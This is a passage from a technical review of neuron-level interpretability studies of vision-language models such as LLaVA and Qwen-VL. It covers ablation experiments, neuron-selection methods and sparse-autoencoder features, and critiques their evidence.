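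Editing is also weaker evidence than removal that a neuron carried the original answer. A successful edit shows only that changing the neuron's output vector can produce a new answer, which requires little more than the neuron being active at the right moment.

Masking neurons in the components that process images gives a clearer but less surprising result. When Lu and colleagues masked 17–30% of the neurons in LLaVA's vision encoder, its captions stopped matching the pictures but remained fluent. Masking between 30 and 150 of the 9,216 neurons in InstructBLIP's Q-Former had a similar effect. However, the models don't use these components when they receive only text, so the results provide little evidence about visual neurons inside the backbone.

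### Text positions and visual functions

The two-way test could fail even if every label were right about tokens. *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025) looked for neurons that help a model detect when a question mentions something the picture doesn't show. It selected 100 neurons from each of the 8th through 16th layers, for a total of 900 of the backbone's 352,256.

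The researchers changed these neurons' activations only at meaningful text tokens, excluding punctuation. Suppressing the neurons made the model worse at noticing that something was absent. Amplifying them raised accuracy on questions whose correct answer was "no" from 48.0% to 50.5%, while changing the same number of randomly chosen neurons made little difference. The gain is small, but the direction of both effects fits the proposed function.

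These neurons act on words, but their function is to compare words with a picture. A rule based on token type could therefore label some of them text neurons, even though removing them would mainly harm the model's answers to questions about pictures.

The measurements behind the labels are not good guides to a neuron's importance either. In *From Heads to Neurons* (2025), Wang and colleagues used several formulas to choose 1% of the neurons in LLaVA-1.5 7B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, then set those neurons to zero. Their own method, HONES, first finds the attention heads that a task depends on. It then selects the neurons whose contribution to the correct answer falls most when those heads are disrupted. The table shows the percentage of its original score that each model lost on picture questions and on captioning.

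| Neurons chosen by | LLaVA, questions | LLaVA, captions | Qwen, questions | Qwen, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation frequency | 11.3 | 8.7 | 5.0 | 14.5 |
| Mean activation | 6.8 | 11.9 | 22.1 | 9.9 |
| Entropy | 3.2 | 12.2 | −2.4 | 6.2 |
| HONES | 27.3 | 19.8 | 36.5 | 24.8 |
| Random | 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 |

The three activation measures usually do better than chance, but none is consistently the best. Of the three, entropy finds the most important neurons for LLaVA's captions, yet removing the neurons it selects for Qwen's questions slightly improves the score. HONES has an advantage because it uses the correct answers to choose neurons, although the researchers tested it on different pictures from those used for the selection.

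The study also tested reading text in pictures. The table omits the losses for the three activation measures on this test because they are identical in both models to two decimal places, which is probably a copying error.

Every task in this study includes a picture, so the study can't show whether any of these neurons are specific to images. It does suggest that specific functions are hard to isolate. Neurons that ranked high for several tasks mattered more than those that ranked high for only one, especially when question answering was among the tasks.

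### Models that depend on few neurons or on many

Ablation results are only comparable if models react to damage in similar ways, and some studies suggest they don't. Lu and colleagues found five neurons in LLaVA-1.5 7B, near the two ends of the backbone, with three in layer 1 and two in layer 30. In InstructBLIP, the number of neurons needed ranged from 1,200 to 10,600, depending on the object in the picture.

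Part of that gap may come from the difference in ranking methods. The researchers ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation size alone, but InstructBLIP's by activation multiplied by gradient. If InstructBLIP has a few critical neurons with large activations and small gradients, they would rank far down its list. The researchers' lower figure of four for LLaVA is a count of entries in the feed-forward layer's output vector, which are not neurons in the usual sense.

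In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026) contrast LLaVA-1.5 7B with PaliGemma 3B and Qwen2-VL 7B (both 2024). They trained classifiers to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer was correct, then switched off the units the classifiers relied on most.

In LLaVA's last layer, switching off the top five units lowered accuracy on 200 questions from 54.5% to 52.5%. Accuracy at identifying objects fell from 100% to 91.7%. Switching off five random units had no effect. In PaliGemma, switching off the top ten units lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. The researchers then switched off random units in one late layer of each of the other two models. Switching off 1,000 units in PaliGemma, about half the layer by their count, lowered accuracy by one point, while switching off 2,000 in Qwen2-VL raised it by two points. They conclude that LLaVA depends on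 a fragile bottleneck, while the other two models spread the same function across many units.

The experiments don't establish that contrast. LLaVA's two-point loss is four questions out of 200, and the researchers never removed a random half of a layer from LLaVA, so it might have tolerated that too. The tests of the other models used 100 questions each. When the researchers bypassed the whole feed-forward step in Qwen2-VL's layer 25, accuracy rose from 55% to 65%, which probably reflects the noise in such a small test more than any effect of the layer.

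The count of units is also misleading because Mann and colleagues measure their percentages against the width of the residual stream, which is 2,048 for PaliGemma and 3,584 for Qwen2-VL. A feed-forward layer in these models has several times as many neurons, so "half the layer" doesn't mean half of its neurons.

The result for Qwen2-VL suggests that a model can do a particular task without one late layer, because the residual stream carries information past it. It doesn't show that Qwen models tolerate damage in general. Removing 1% of neurons with HONES reduced Qwen2.5-VL's performance on picture questions more than LLaVA's. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* reports 4,703 units that were important both in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and in a text-only mathematics model from the same family. Switching them off reduced accuracy to zero on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions with pictures,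 while removing the same number of random units did much less harm. The score of zero suggests that the model stopped giving usable answers at all. Most of these units are in the attention layers, so they are not feed-forward neurons.

Both kinds of result can mislead a test of visual and text neurons. Suppose a set of 3,500 visual neurons includes the few that LLaVA needs to produce text. Removing the set would ruin LLaVA's answers to both picture and text questions, so the other neurons in the set would seem to serve both modalities. Excluding those few neurons from every set before the comparison would prevent this.

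Removing a group of visual neurons from one layer may have no effect even if the model normally uses them, because other neurons or later layers may take over. Removing larger groups across several layers would help reveal their role, as would measuring the probability of the correct answer, which can fall well before accuracy does.

### Features as an alternative to neurons

If many neurons are polysemantic, the labels may predict meaning and function poorly because neurons are the wrong units to sort. Researchers can instead sort features, the patterns that a sparse autoencoder extracts from the residual stream.

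*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) used this approach on LLaVA-1.5. For some ImageNet classes, it compared the 1% of features most active for images of the class with the 1% most active for text about it. The two sets overlapped for most of these classes. This fits the idea of shared concepts, but the paper describes the result as preliminary and qualitative. Some features may be active for almost any input, so a useful baseline would be the overlap between images of one class and text about another.

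Classifying autoencoder features instead of neurons still depends on a selection criterion, because the training data influence which features the autoencoder finds. *Line of Sight* (2025) trained autoencoders on the backbone of LLaVA-NeXT (2024) and stresses that the data need a balance of image and text tokens. With many more image tokens, training would favor using most of the features for images, and the share of "visual features" would partly reflect the token balance.

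*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) shows that an autoencoder's features depend on which tokens it is trained on. The researchers took autoencoders trained on text-only language models and trained them further on vision-language models built from the same backbones (LLaVA-MORE, PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5), using 50,000 pairs of pictures and questions. Autoencoders trained further on only the text tokens reconstructed the activations best and stayed closest to the original features. Those trained on image tokens, or on both, moved further from the original features, mainly in the early layers. The researchers attribute this to a gap between the projector's output and the vectors that the language model normally processes.

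The same starting point allows a more direct test of shared meaning than the top-sample method. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) takes already described features from the text-only model Gemma-2-2b and checks whether the descriptions of those active on image tokens fit the picture. It leaves out the text positions, where the question's words would activate matching features anyway. Researchers could do the same with neurons by describing them from text alone and then testing the descriptions on pictures.

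### The case for single neurons in late 2026

Two recent works argue that researchers may have given up on neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputes the common view that neurons mix unrelated concepts. He estimates that around nine in ten neurons in one open language model have a single main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic researchers found that neurons seldom contribute two unrelated concepts at the same time.

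Neither result contradicts the examples from LLaVA, because a neuron can contribute to doughnuts in one picture and carrots in another without contributing to both at once. The estimate for a language model also may not carry over to a backbone that has since learned to process image tokens, because a neuron with one role in text could have acquired another in pictures.

Cammarata's condition about signs could explain some of the apparent mixing, though. Xu and colleagues appear to record only the gate's output, which doesn't show whether a neuron adds or subtracts its output vector. Suppose a neuron's gate output is 2 on both doughnut patches and carrot patches, but the factor it is multiplied by is 3 on doughnuts and −3 on carrots. The products are 6 and −6, so the neuron adds its output vector on doughnuts and subtracts it on carrots, yet the recorded activations are identical and the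 neuron looks polysemantic. Separating the products by sign would show how many polysemantic neurons in LLaVA work this way, and whether some that look multimodal respond to pictures with one sign and to text with the other.
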